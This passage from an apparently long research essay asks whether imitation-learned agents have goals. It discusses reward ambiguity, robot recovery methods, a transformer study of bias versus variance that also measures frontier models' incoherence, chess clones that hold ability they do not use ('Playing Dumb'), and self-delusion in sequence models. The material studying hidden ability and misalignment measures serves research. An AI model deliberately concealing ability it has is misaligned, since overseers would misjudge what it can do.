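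If Φ is the total future reward the expert expects from each state, including the bonus for variety that the expert receives in this theory, r′ becomes ln π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. A reward for driving in the lane centre and a reward for copying the expert's steering therefore explain the same recordings equally well. Inverse reinforcement learning could return the second, which contains no information that a perfect clone lacks.

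The two rewards favor different actions when the dynamics change. In a car with reversed steering, the reward for copying would favor turning away from the center. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that, for this reason, a reward learned in one environment may stop producing the best behavior in another, and proposes a method for learning rewards that carry over. Demonstrations in both kinds of car would also help tell the two rewards apart, because the expert would turn the wheel in opposite directions but still end up in the center. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to resolve the ambiguity.

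SAILOR's demonstrations for each task come from a single environment, so they aren't enough to determine which reward the expert had. SAILOR avoids part of the problem because its reward model scores states, not actions, so it can't simply reward copying a movement. It can still reward the expert's habits, as in the example of the can.

### How DARP reacts to an unfamiliar state

Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, developed DARP to get more out of the demonstrations alone. An ordinary clone uses the demonstrations only in training. DARP keeps them and consults them at every step. It finds the k recorded states most similar to the current one, also taking the preceding states into account. For each of them, a network receives the recorded state, the expert's action there, and the difference between that state and the current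 one, and proposes an action. In the basic version, DARP carries out the average of the proposals:

a = (1/k) Σᵢ f(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ − s)

where s is the current state, sᵢ and aᵢ are the i-th recorded state and action, and f is the network. Training penalizes disagreement with the expert, as in ordinary cloning.

Suppose the recordings include cars up to ten centimetres left of the lane centre, and the drivers steered one degree to the right for every five centimetres. A car 20 centimetres out is in an unfamiliar state, but it differs from the outermost recorded cars by ten centimetres, and differences of that size are common in the recordings. If f has learned that another ten centimetres requires another two degrees, DARP adds two degrees to the two used at ten centimetres and steers four. A car half a metre out differs from even the nearest recorded car by 40 centimetres, more than any difference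 in the recordings, so the method becomes less reliable.

Pfeifer and colleagues found signs of this mechanism in six pairs of runs in which DARP succeeded and a clone failed. When the two runs began to diverge, the current state was less likely than 99% of the training states, but its differences from recorded states were not unusual. In a separate comparison, DARP performed much worse when the network wasn't given these differences, and it performed poorly when the recorded states were chosen at random.

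DARP raised the success rate on a block-stacking task from 47% to 72%, and over 50 trials with a real robot assembling a small table, it raised the rate from 44% to 92%. It also improved diffusion policies, the kind of clone that SAILOR beat, raising their success rates on three simulated tasks from 52% to 82%, from 44% to 72% and from 54% to 66%. SAILOR was tested on at least one of these three tasks, stacking blocks. But the policies in the DARP tests received a short numerical description of the state, whereas SAILOR worked from camera images and learned from different demonstrations, so the results don't show how much of SAILOR's lead DARP would have closed. Still, a diffusion-policy clone can be improved a lot without practice or a search over outcomes.

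### Taking over from a failing clone

To test recovery directly, Pfeifer and colleagues ran a clone in situations where they knew it would fail. Every ten steps, they copied the simulation and let DARP take over in the copy. In the block-stacking task, DARP still scored highly when it took over as late as about halfway through the clone's run. With Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it could take over as late as about 80% of the way through and still score highly.

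The earliest copies are not very informative, because the clone may not have gone wrong yet. The informative ones come after the clone has started to drift and before DARP stops succeeding. DARP's failures in the later copies are also ambiguous, because even the expert might not be able to recover a hopping robot that is already falling, and the experiment didn't include an expert taking over from the same states.

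Another clone might have managed some of these rescues too. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind with robot policies that follow written instructions. A policy recovered from states produced by its own failures in only 15% to 20% of attempts, while other policies recovered from the same states in 58% to 70%. Part of this gap comes from how the states were selected, because each came from a run that its own policy had failed, and the researchers kept only those from which their reference policies recovered between 10% and 90% of the time. But the result shows that a policy of the same kind can successfully take over from a failing one. In the same benchmark, a policy called UnifoLM completed 98.83% of tasks from normal starts and only 48% from disrupted states, while another, π₀.₅, completed 94.17% and 64.40%. Performance from normal starts therefore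 didn't determine which policy recovered better.

DARP uses only recorded states and actions, without practice or reward. It has no component that predicts the next state or compares possible results. A network could in principle learn to do these things internally, but nothing in DARP's design or training requires it. Judging from its design, DARP seems to recover by extending the expert's reactions a little beyond the recordings.

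### What the clones were missing

DARP's results suggest that the clones lacked a good way to extend what they had learned to nearby states. The demonstrations already contained enough information for some recoveries, but the clones didn't use it. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* supports this with a different method, PARS. During training, PARS alters the robot's reading of its own position, leaves the first part of the planned movement free, and requires the later part to rejoin the demonstration. The recorded movement serves as a destination, as in comma.ai's anchored model, but only during training. PARS raised the average success rate across 51 simulated tasks without practice or further expert help.

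Both methods face an easy version of the problem in one respect. PARS displaces only the robot's joints and gripper, and a conventional controller moves the joints to their planned positions. PARS doesn't teach the robot what to do with a can that has rolled away. SAILOR's practice includes such accidents, so it may recover from mistakes that neither DARP nor PARS could handle. *Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation*, which applies a similar search to simulated driving, also reports recoveries from situations where the base policy fails.

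SAILOR has a goal and recovers from its errors, but no one specified that goal. SAILOR learned its reward model from the same demonstrations as the clone, together with its own practice runs. Those runs were the only new information about the task, and they supplied both the dynamics and the contrast between the learner's states and the expert's. So the clone may have failed because it lacked a goal, or only because it lacked experience of what happens off the expert's path.

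An experiment could separate these by keeping SAILOR's world model and practice data and replacing only its reward model with Sun and Song's rule of moving toward the nearest familiar view. If the modified system recovered just as often, SAILOR's advantage would come mostly from predicting what its actions do. If it recovered less often, particularly when the quickest way to finish the task led through unfamiliar states, the reward model's scoring of outcomes would matter too.

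## Transformers trained to copy an optimizer

When the experts are drivers or robot demonstrators, researchers have to infer their goals. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using as its expert a short program with a known goal, the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to copy the program's steps toward that point. They wanted to find out whether the transformers first learn what the goal is or how to reach it reliably.

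### The expert and its clones

The bowl is the function

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where x is a position with four coordinates, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A sets how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. It curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, so it is more like a long, narrow valley than a round bowl.

At every position, the expert steps in the direction in which f falls fastest. The step is always 0.005 long, however steep the slope:

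u = −0.005 × A(x − b) / ‖A(x − b)‖

The double bars stand for the length of what is inside them. Hägele and colleagues started the expert from 20,000 random points around b and recorded 4,096 steps from each. This gave them about 80 million pairs, each made up of a position and the step the expert took there. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation.

The clones process these pairs as text. Each coordinate becomes a sign, a power of ten and five digits, so a pair takes 56 symbols. The clone learns to predict each symbol from the ones before it. The clones range in size from about 47,000 to about 5 million parameters. The text never includes A or b, so anything a clone learns about them has to be in its weights.

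In the test, every clone runs for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting positions, following its own predictions. Software adds each predicted step to the position and gives the clone only the new position. The clone always outputs the symbol it assigns the highest probability, so the same start leads to the same run.

This setup rules out some of the usual explanations for a failed recovery. The expert's demonstrations contain no wandering or hesitation. The software adds each step to the current position, so a step has the same effect everywhere. The clone therefore doesn't have to learn dynamics, and the environment doesn't amplify its errors. A clone that ends up in the wrong place must have lacked data, precision or the expert's goal.

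### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues split a clone's error into two parts. Let xᵢ be the point where run i ends and x̄ the average of all these endpoints. Then

average of ‖xᵢ − b‖² = ‖x̄ − b‖² + average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Here the lengths are weighted by A, so a miss in a steep direction counts for more. The first term on the right is the squared *bias*, which measures how far the average endpoint is from the target. The second is the *variance*, which measures how widely the endpoints scatter. If two runs on a line end 1 and 3 units above b, their average is 2 units off, so the squared bias is 4. Each run is 1 unit from the average, so the variance is 1, or 20% of the total error. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the total error *incoherence*. It is meant to distinguish a system that pursues the right target unreliably from one with the wrong target, which would end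 up in the same wrong place every time.

Larger clones had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Variance also made up a growing share of the error as each run went on. The small clones eventually could no longer follow the expert's path and stalled, which reduced their variance and its share of their error. Larger clones followed the path for longer, and the largest matched it almost perfectly.

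Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn to target the right objective before they become reliable optimizers. If so, the argument from failed recovery would be wrong about these clones, because they would have the expert's goal but be unable to pursue it reliably over many steps.

### When a good copy has high variance

A much simpler clone helps to check this conclusion. It lives on a line and follows the rule

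action = −k(x − b)

Each step multiplies its distance from b by 1 − k, so it returns to b from any distance if k is between 0 and 2. The table shows runs that start 1 and 3 units above b under three rules.

| Rule | Average squared error after 200 steps | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting positions) | 5 | 20% |
| −0.01(x − b) | 0.09 | 20% |
| The same rule, aimed 0.5 above b | 0.51 | 4% |
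| The expert's rule, 0.005 toward b at every step | 2 | 50% |

The clone with the wrong target fits the idea behind the measure. Its two runs converge on the same wrong place, so almost all of the remaining error is bias. But under the expert's rule, variance's share of the error rises from 20% to 50% even though nothing has gone wrong. Both runs have moved one unit toward b, which brings their average closer to the target but leaves them as far apart as before.

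Later on, the expert's steps are too long to land exactly on b, so it hops back and forth across it. If the expert in the four-dimensional bowl keeps its step length to the end, its runs should finish scattered closely around b and average almost exactly b. Nearly all of its tiny error would then be variance, and a perfect clone's error would have the same high share of variance. So the growing share of variance, both along a run and with model size, could partly come from copying this expert well. Comparing each clone's bias and variance with the expert's at the same step would show how large this effect is.

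The bias of the small clones is also ambiguous. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from an inclination toward some other outcome, and that the small clones clearly had the first kind. One of the paper's authors replied that a lack of ability could itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is true, but it doesn't show what a clone is aiming for. A clone that gets stuck on one side of the valley and a clone that walks steadily to the wrong point both have a large bias, but only the second looks as if it has a different goal. The falling bias may therefore mean that larger clones get stuck less, not that they have replaced a wrong target with the right one. The authors also replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that they had studied something narrower, which was how consistent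 a model's errors are from one sample to the next.

Hägele and colleagues applied the same measure to language models in use in mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, variance made up more of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In larger models, variance made up less of the error on easy questions but often more of it on the hardest. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the effect of longer reasoning may come from the questions, since a long argument can plausibly lead to more of the possible answers than a short one.

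Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found another problem, similar to the one with the expert's hops. When a model's most common answer is correct, the measure counts almost all of its error as variance. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets an incoherence of 1, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the hardest questions with four other measures of inconsistency, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. In each of three model families, the largest model was less inconsistent than the smallest on all four measures.

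These results have less to do with cloning in any case. Developers trained most of these models by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation, and there is no single expert whose action in each situation could be compared with the model's. (Language models can also be affected by mistakes in the text they have already written, which is a separate problem.)

### Too little data or too little precision

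Lack of data is not the most likely reason the small clones went off course. The expert started from random points all around b, so a clone that strays from one path often ends up near another. There are still gaps, because 18,000 training runs in four dimensions amount to only about 12 starting positions per dimension. But all the clones learned from the same recordings, and the larger ones stayed on course for longer. Either the larger clones were better at filling the gaps, or they were more precise where the data had no gaps.

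The clone needs to know its position in the valley precisely. The valley has a curvature of 1 in one direction along its floor and 50 in another direction across it. On the floor, one unit from b, the expert walks straight along the floor. If it is 0.02 to one side, a distance of only four steps, the slope across the floor is 50 × 0.02 = 1, the same as the slope along it, so the expert's direction turns by 45 degrees. At a tenth of a unit from b, a shift of 0.002 causes the same turn. A clone that is slightly wrong about its position relative to the floor will therefore head in quite the wrong direction, even in a region that the recordings cover well.

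The training score doesn't reflect how far each mistake moves the clone. It penalizes a wrong sign no more than a wrong final digit if the clone was equally sure of both. For a step of 0.004 along one coordinate, a wrong sign puts the clone 0.008 away from where it should be, but a wrong final digit puts it off by less than a millionth.

Liu et al. (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, report that attention in transformers has trouble with high-precision multiplication, and that with the usual training methods, precision eventually stops improving. They also trained a different network, BaseConv, on the steps of gradient descent, which also moves downhill but takes shorter steps as the slope flattens. When they applied the network repeatedly to its own output, it worked as a precise and general numerical method. So a network can learn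 to optimize by imitating an optimizer, and a transformer's failure to do so may be due more to its architecture than to imitation.

Small imprecisions can matter even more when the environment is unstable. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) followed clones through training, during which each small batch of examples changes the weights a little. These changes barely affected the cloning loss, but the reward over long runs swung sharply up and down because unstable dynamics amplified tiny differences in the clones' actions. Using a running average of the weights was surprisingly effective at preventing these swings, although it added no new data or information about the expert's goal. Errors matter less in the valley because they only shift the clone's position and don't grow by themselves, though a clone can still fail to correct them.

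### Where the target is stored

Suppose that a clone did copy its expert precisely. Take the clone on a line again, with b = 3 and k = 0.1. Its rule, −0.1(x − 3), can also be written as

action = 0.3 − 0.1x

A network trained on the expert's actions could learn the numbers 0.3 and 0.1 without storing 3. It would still return to 3 from any distance, but 3 would exist only as the point where its action is zero.

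The two ways of writing the rule produce identical behavior until someone changes a stored number. If the system stores b and k separately, doubling k to 0.2 makes it approach 3 faster. If it stores 0.3 and 0.1, doubling the second number makes it settle at 1.5. So the first system stores its target separately from its speed, while the second system's target is only the ratio of its two stored numbers.

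Like the kart controller, the second system has no goal under the working definition, because it doesn't select its actions for where they lead. If someone reversed the effect of its actions, it would keep moving away from 3 at increasing speed, since its rule doesn't check whether the distance is shrinking. One could still argue that it has the goal of reaching 3, because it gets there from every starting point and after every push, and assuming that it is trying to get there is a good way to predict its behavior.

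The expert in this experiment hardly meets this standard either. On a fixed bowl, the expert's step depends only on its current position, just as the clone's does. But the expert's program takes f as an input, so given a bowl with a different lowest point, it moves to that point instead. Hägele and colleagues trained their clones on a single bowl, so training didn't require the clones to keep the target separate from the rest of the rule, and the clones have no input through which anyone could give them a new target. Hägele and colleagues write that the models learn the right objective. Their evidence is that the models' runs end near b on average, which a fixed set of reactions could also produce.

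The experiment would be more informative with many bowls. The training text would include A and b, and the test would use lowest points not seen in training. A clone that reached these new points would at least be treating the destination as a separate variable, as comma.ai's world model does with its anchor. It might still calculate each step from a formula that doesn't take into account where the step leads.

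The rule on a line also shows that a failure to return can reveal very little about the target. With k = 2.1, every action still points toward 3, and the action at 3 is still zero. But each step overshoots and leaves the clone 1.1 times as far away on the other side, so a clone that starts one unit from the target is about 117 units away after 50 steps. With k = 0.1, it would be within 0.01 of the target by then. If the clone with k = 0.1 has the goal of reaching 3, it is hard to see why the clone with k = 2.1 doesn't, since they differ only in how strongly they react.

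## Chess clones in positions reached by random moves

The optimizer in the previous section never took a bad step, but people who play chess online often make bad moves. A clone trained on their games may therefore fail because it predicts their mistakes. Chess is good for testing this explanation because players have ratings and engines can evaluate every move.

### A clone trained on the text of games

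In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on the text of 16 million games from the website Lichess. Each network learned to predict every character of a game, written like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", from the characters before it. Neither network received the rules or a picture of the board. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, still made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

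Karvonen examined the networks with *linear probes*. In these networks, the activity at each layer is a list of 512 numbers, and a linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from weighted sums of those numbers. Probes on the larger network identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four. The network had apparently learned to estimate skill from the moves, since skill helps to predict a player's next move.

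Karvonen then had the networks play Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at its weakest setting, rated about 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. Counting a draw as half a win, the larger network scored 69.6% from the normal start but only 16.7% after random moves. Taken alone, this result makes it look as if the clone's skill disappears outside the states it was trained on.

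The skill probe suggested another possibility, which Karvonen tested by changing the network's activity during play:

1. He averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players, between turns 25 and 35, and did the same for 2,000 games by weak players.
2. He subtracted the second average from the first. The result, a list of 512 numbers for each layer, is the *skill vector*.
3. While the network played, he added a tenth of this vector to its activity at layers 11 to 15, without any further training.

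He also tried subtracting the vector. Each score in the table comes from 5,000 games.

| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

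The vector hardly helped from the normal start, but after random moves it multiplied the larger network's score by 2.6.

### Why a good prediction can be a bad move

Karvonen's explanation is that strong players rarely open a game with moves that look random. If a game begins that way, the players are probably weak, so the most accurate prediction is that they will keep playing badly. In his blog post on the experiment, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, he compares this to the early language model GPT-3, which answered nonsense questions with more nonsense but could point out the nonsense if the prompt gave it that option.

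A few odd moves are enough to change the prediction a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each one is 1.5 times as likely to come from a weak player as from a strong one. After ten such moves, even odds have become about 58 to 1 in favour of a weak player. If strong players would find the best move in the current position 80% of the time and weak players 20%, a good predictor now gives that move a probability of about 21%, compared with 50% when the odds were even. (A clone's own mistakes are evidence of the same kind, because they become part of the text it continues.)

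When Karvonen applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it classified the players as weak in 99.4% of them. The probe was trained on real games, so it might be unreliable on these. But the two networks' scores support the same explanation. A larger network should be better at both playing chess and predicting weak players' moves, so its lead should shrink when the opening suggests that the players are weak. The larger network scored 20 points more than the smaller one from the normal start, but only one point more after random moves. Adding the skill vector raised its lead to 12 points.

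### Other reasons for the drop

Random moves can also leave one side without its queen, which changing the network's activity can't reverse. But this should favour each side about equally often, which pulls the scores toward 50%. If a third of the positions were already decided, half of them for each side, and the clone scored its usual 69.6% in the rest, it would score about 63% overall. It actually scored 16.7%, so it must also have played the positions worse. Lopsided positions also can't explain the improvement from 16.7% to 43.2% with the vector, because the starting positions were of the same kind with and without it.

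The skill vector might do something other than change the network's estimate of the players' skill. Games by strong and weak players differ in many ways by turn 25, including the positions on the board, and the vector contains all of these differences. A second vector, which Karvonen took from the weights of the skill probe, gave almost the same result, 42.2%, so the effect doesn't depend on one way of measuring the difference. The gain from the normal start was smaller than one might expect if the vector simply improved the network's chess, but Karvonen points out that there was little room for a gain there, because the average rating in the training games was 1,690, already above the network's own level. Adding a random vector of the same length would be another useful control.

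The scores with the vector subtracted are weaker evidence. In games from the normal starting position, subtracting it cut the larger network's score to 11.9%, either because the network was now predicting weak players or because the change had damaged its play. Over 98% of its moves were still legal, which rules out only severe damage. It is harder to see how damage could produce the improvement after random moves.

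That improvement restored only about half of the lost score. Karvonen writes in the blog post that he can't tell whether the network generalizes poorly to such games or whether a better intervention would uncover more ability. He reported the best result among the settings he tried, but his search wasn't exhaustive.

A clone trained only on a strong engine's moves also plays worse in unfamiliar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's preferred move in about 525 million positions. The positions came from games people played on Lichess, but the network learned Stockfish's move even where the people had played badly. Its input was the current position, without the earlier moves.

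They entered it in tournaments against five weak settings of Stockfish. In ordinary chess it came third, 115 rating points ahead of Stockfish level 2. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, it came fifth, 124 points behind the same level. It had gone from winning roughly two-thirds of the points against that opponent to roughly a third. Full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the openings gave no sign of weak players. The loss therefore probably reflects a real lack of coverage. (On Lichess, where the network played people and other programs, its ratings were 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the people also relied on memorized openings and lost their advantage when the pieces were shuffled.)

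Even with the skill vector added in both cases, Karvonen's larger network was still about 210 rating points worse after random moves than from the normal start. The difference in Chess960 was similar, at about 240 points. This similarity may be a coincidence, since shuffled pieces and random moves are different disturbances, but it makes it plausible that lack of coverage explains much of the remaining gap.

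### Better play without a goal of winning

In the blog post, Karvonen describes the network with the skill vector as "trying" to win. The quotation marks are his, and they are needed because a clone can become stronger without any part of it selecting moves for the results they lead to.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess transformers only on games by players below a certain rating. With a limit of 1000 or 1300, the clones played at about 1500, better than every player in their training data, when they nearly always chose the move to which they assigned the highest probability. This advantage disappeared when they picked moves at random in proportion to the predicted probabilities.

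The explanation is that choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote. Suppose a player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of 20 worse moves at random. Each worse move then has a probability of 3%. A clone that has learned these frequencies exactly and always plays the most frequent move makes no mistakes, although the player errs in three positions out of five. The clone gets this far by counting, without looking ahead or comparing results. (When Zhang, Zhu and their colleagues set the limit at 1500, the clone didn't outperform its players, which they attribute to less variety in the data.)

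Karvonen's skill vector may similarly just switch the network from predicting what weak players do in a position to predicting what strong players do there. A network that predicts strong players well might look ahead as they do, or it might recognize patterns that usually go with their moves. The scores against Stockfish are consistent with either.

### A clone that receives the player's rating

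Karvonen had to infer which players the network was predicting. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, instead gave their clone both players' ratings. They trained it on 169 million Lichess games to predict a person's next move from those ratings and the current position. An experimenter can therefore change only the rating while keeping the board and the network's weights fixed.

In about 22% of the positions in one test, Maia-2 switched from a worse move to the best one as the rating it was given increased, and it kept choosing the best move at all higher ratings. Maia-2 could therefore find the best move in these positions even when it played a worse one at a lower rating. This test is similar to the one proposed for the drifting car, which used the labels "novice" and "professional".

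But the low rating might have removed something the network needs to find the move. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Playing Dumb*, using 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest of its 11 rating settings but finds the best move at the higher ones. A blunder here is a move that lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points.

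Jiao and colleagues first wrote a program to check for 172 chess concepts. In most of these, a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others concern threats to the king or queen, *forks* (one piece attacks several others at once), *pins* (a piece can't move without exposing its king), and features such as open files. They then trained linear probes to detect each concept from Maia-2's activity, using examples of which half contained the concept.

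The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and for a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. So when Maia-2 leaves a bishop undefended at a low rating, its activity usually contains the information that the bishop is in danger.

Maia-2's design makes this constancy less surprising. Its first stage processes the board without receiving the ratings, which affect only the two transformer blocks that follow. Anything the first stage computes about attacked pieces is therefore the same at every rating setting, and the later blocks only have to preserve it.

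Tang and colleagues had also found, using probes, that Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position was easier to read from the activity after the transformer blocks when the rating was high. Simpler facts, such as whether a player could capture the opposing queen, showed no such trend. The evaluation was easier to read before those blocks than after them. Whatever the rating, Maia-2 seems to work out something about who is winning and then partly discard it. All 172 concepts in the newer study concern the current board, so the constant accuracy doesn't show whether Maia-2 represents plans several moves deep.

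### How much the new output layer learned

Jiao and colleagues next asked whether they could recover better moves from Maia-2's activity at low ratings. The model's last layer turns 1,024 numbers into a score for every possible move. They kept the rest of the network fixed and retrained a separate copy of this layer to pick the best move for each of 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions.

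They also tried a method without retraining. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses the activity as a large set of features, here 16,384, with only a few active at a time. For each concept, they found the features that best indicated its presence, multiplied them by 2 to 20, and fed the result back into Maia-2. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features. The table shows how often each version picked the best move in positions kept out of training.

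| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Jiao and colleagues chose positions in which Maia-2 fails at the lowest setting and succeeds at the highest. This selection produces a large gap between the two settings, so the first column doesn't show how well Maia-2 usually plays. The important result is how much of the gap each change closes.

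The jump from 14.4% to 82.8% might mean that the activity at low ratings already determined the best move and the old layer didn't use it. Or the new layer might have learned some chess of its own. Its roughly 1.9 million weights are only 8.2% of the network, but that is a lot for the few hundred training positions available for the rarest concepts. Memorizing those positions wouldn't help on new ones, though, and the layer can only form weighted sums of the numbers it receives, so it couldn't find the right move if those numbers didn't reflect where the pieces stood.

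Jiao and colleagues also trained copies of the layer using only the activity at the highest rating. At ratings below 1200, these copies still picked the best move 80.0% of the time. Their training included no low-rating activity, so they can't have learned a special way of correcting it. The information they used to pick the move at the highest rating must also have been present in a similar form at the lowest.

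The most serious problem is that the choice of layer gives the copy a hint. One copy was for the concept that a player's piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. Jiao and colleagues trained and tested it only on positions where this was true and the best move dealt with it, for instance by moving or defending the piece. The copy could learn to favour moves from e5 without weighing this threat against anything else on the board. In a real game, the player has to notice which threat matters, and that is often the hard part.

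When Jiao and colleagues tested each copy on positions for other concepts, it did worse on average than the unchanged layer at every rating band above the lowest. They take this as evidence that retraining didn't simply produce a stronger player, and that each copy brought out knowledge of its own concept. Copies that had learned narrow rules would also do worse on other concepts. But a rule such as "move the piece on e5" can't be the whole explanation, because the layer had to pick the exact move and the rule doesn't determine where the piece goes. Still, 82.8% is probably higher than Maia-2 could score at a low rating without the hint. A single new layer that won more complete games would be better evidence.

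Amplifying features leaves less room for new learning, because no weights change and Jiao and colleagues chose only the number of features and the strength of the amplification, from 20 combinations for each concept and rating. The result at the lowest ratings was 42.7%, against 16.3% for random features, so it can't come from just any disturbance of the network. The probes' accuracy also changed by less than one percentage point, so the amplification mostly didn't add missing information about the concepts. It still contains a hint, since the researchers decided which concept to amplify. Karvonen's skill vector improved the results of complete games without such a hint, since it was the same in every position.

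### Unused ability and the argument from failed recovery

*Playing Dumb* shows in some detail that a clone imitating a weak player can retain information that would support better moves. It doesn't test unfamiliar states, because Maia-2's positions come from ordinary human games. Karvonen's experiment does, but it reveals less about what happens inside the network. Together they make it likely that a clone can fail far from its training data while having ability it isn't using.

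If a clone plays badly after random moves because it lacks data or precision, a more accurate clone should recover more often. But if a bad position is a sign of a weak player, a more accurate clone can play worse there because it predicts weak play better. More games of the same kind wouldn't fix this, but telling the clone that the player is strong might.

These results could support the argument from failed recovery, since a player who could find better moves but doesn't play them hardly seems to have the goal of winning. This is a fair objection to saying that Karvonen's unmodified network was trying to win. It is a stronger objection than the losses alone, because lack of ability no longer explains all the losses.

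However, the weak players in the training data presumably wanted to win too. A clone that reproduced both their wish to win and their oversights would lose about as often as one that reproduced only their moves. The skill vector is the difference between the network's activity in games by strong players and in games by weak ones. Adding it restored half of the lost score, but it probably did not add the goal of winning, since both groups were trying to win.

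## Language models that treat their own errors as evidence

Karvonen's chess clones were small language models, and models that learn from ordinary text are trained the same way. The writer is the expert, the text so far is the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the action. The penalty is the same as for any clone that chooses from a list of moves. In training, people wrote all the earlier text. When the model writes, it adds its own words to the text it predicts from, so one mistake changes the state for every later prediction.

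The comparison with cloning fits best when a model has been trained only to imitate text. Developers usually add other training. Training on human-written example answers is still cloning, but reinforcement learning is not, because the model produces its own text and the reward depends on the result. A model trained this way has practised continuing from its own text, and the training has favoured right answers over likely ones.

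### Actions that reveal what the expert knew

Writers know things they don't write down, which causes a problem that more text can't solve. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. A model learns from records that list only which box the expert opened and what was inside. In these records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

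Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. If the model watches the expert open a box, it should apply Bayes' theorem:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / P(a)

The expert opens only the right box, so the probability that the prize is in the opened box rises from 1/2 to 1. If the model picks the box itself, without knowing where the prize is, its choice contains no information about θ:

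P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The notation do(a) marks an action that doesn't depend on what the expert knew, so the probability should stay at 1/2. An ordinary sequence model doesn't distinguish such an action from one the expert chose. It picks a box at random, conditions on that choice as part of its history, and predicts the prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The delusion can stop the model from recovering when it has several tries. In another of their examples, a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, the odds that arm 3 is the best should fall to a third of what they were, because a loss is three times as likely if it isn't. But an expert would be six times as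 likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. A model that treats its own pull as an expert's also multiplies the odds by six, so they double.

| Failed pulls of arm 3 | Probability that arm 3 is best, if the pulls count as an expert's | Probability if they count as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

A successful pull would multiply the odds by 18, so under the first rule every pull of arm 3 counts in that arm's favour, whether or not it pays out. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds under each rule. In one run under the first rule, the model pulled the same wrong arm in 19 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. In another, it mostly pulled a different wrong arm, and in the third it found the best one. Under the second rule, the model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

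A planner whose only goal was to win money would also keep pulling arm 3 if it used the probabilities in the middle column. It would persist because it had drawn a wrong conclusion about the machine, so an observer couldn't infer from its persistence that it had no goal.

The remedy Ortega and colleagues propose resembles DAgger, in that an expert who knows the hidden facts supplies the right action in situations the model has reached by itself. The reason is different, though. DAgger has less to offer when a clone already predicts the expert perfectly, whereas the delusion persists however large the model is and however many demonstrations it has. It is harmless only when the observations reveal what the expert knew. (Asking a model for actions that lead to a chosen outcome can cause the same mistake, because the outcome then counts as evidence about hidden facts. The traffic lights that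 turned green in comma.ai's anchored videos look like an example.)

### Expecting to play badly later

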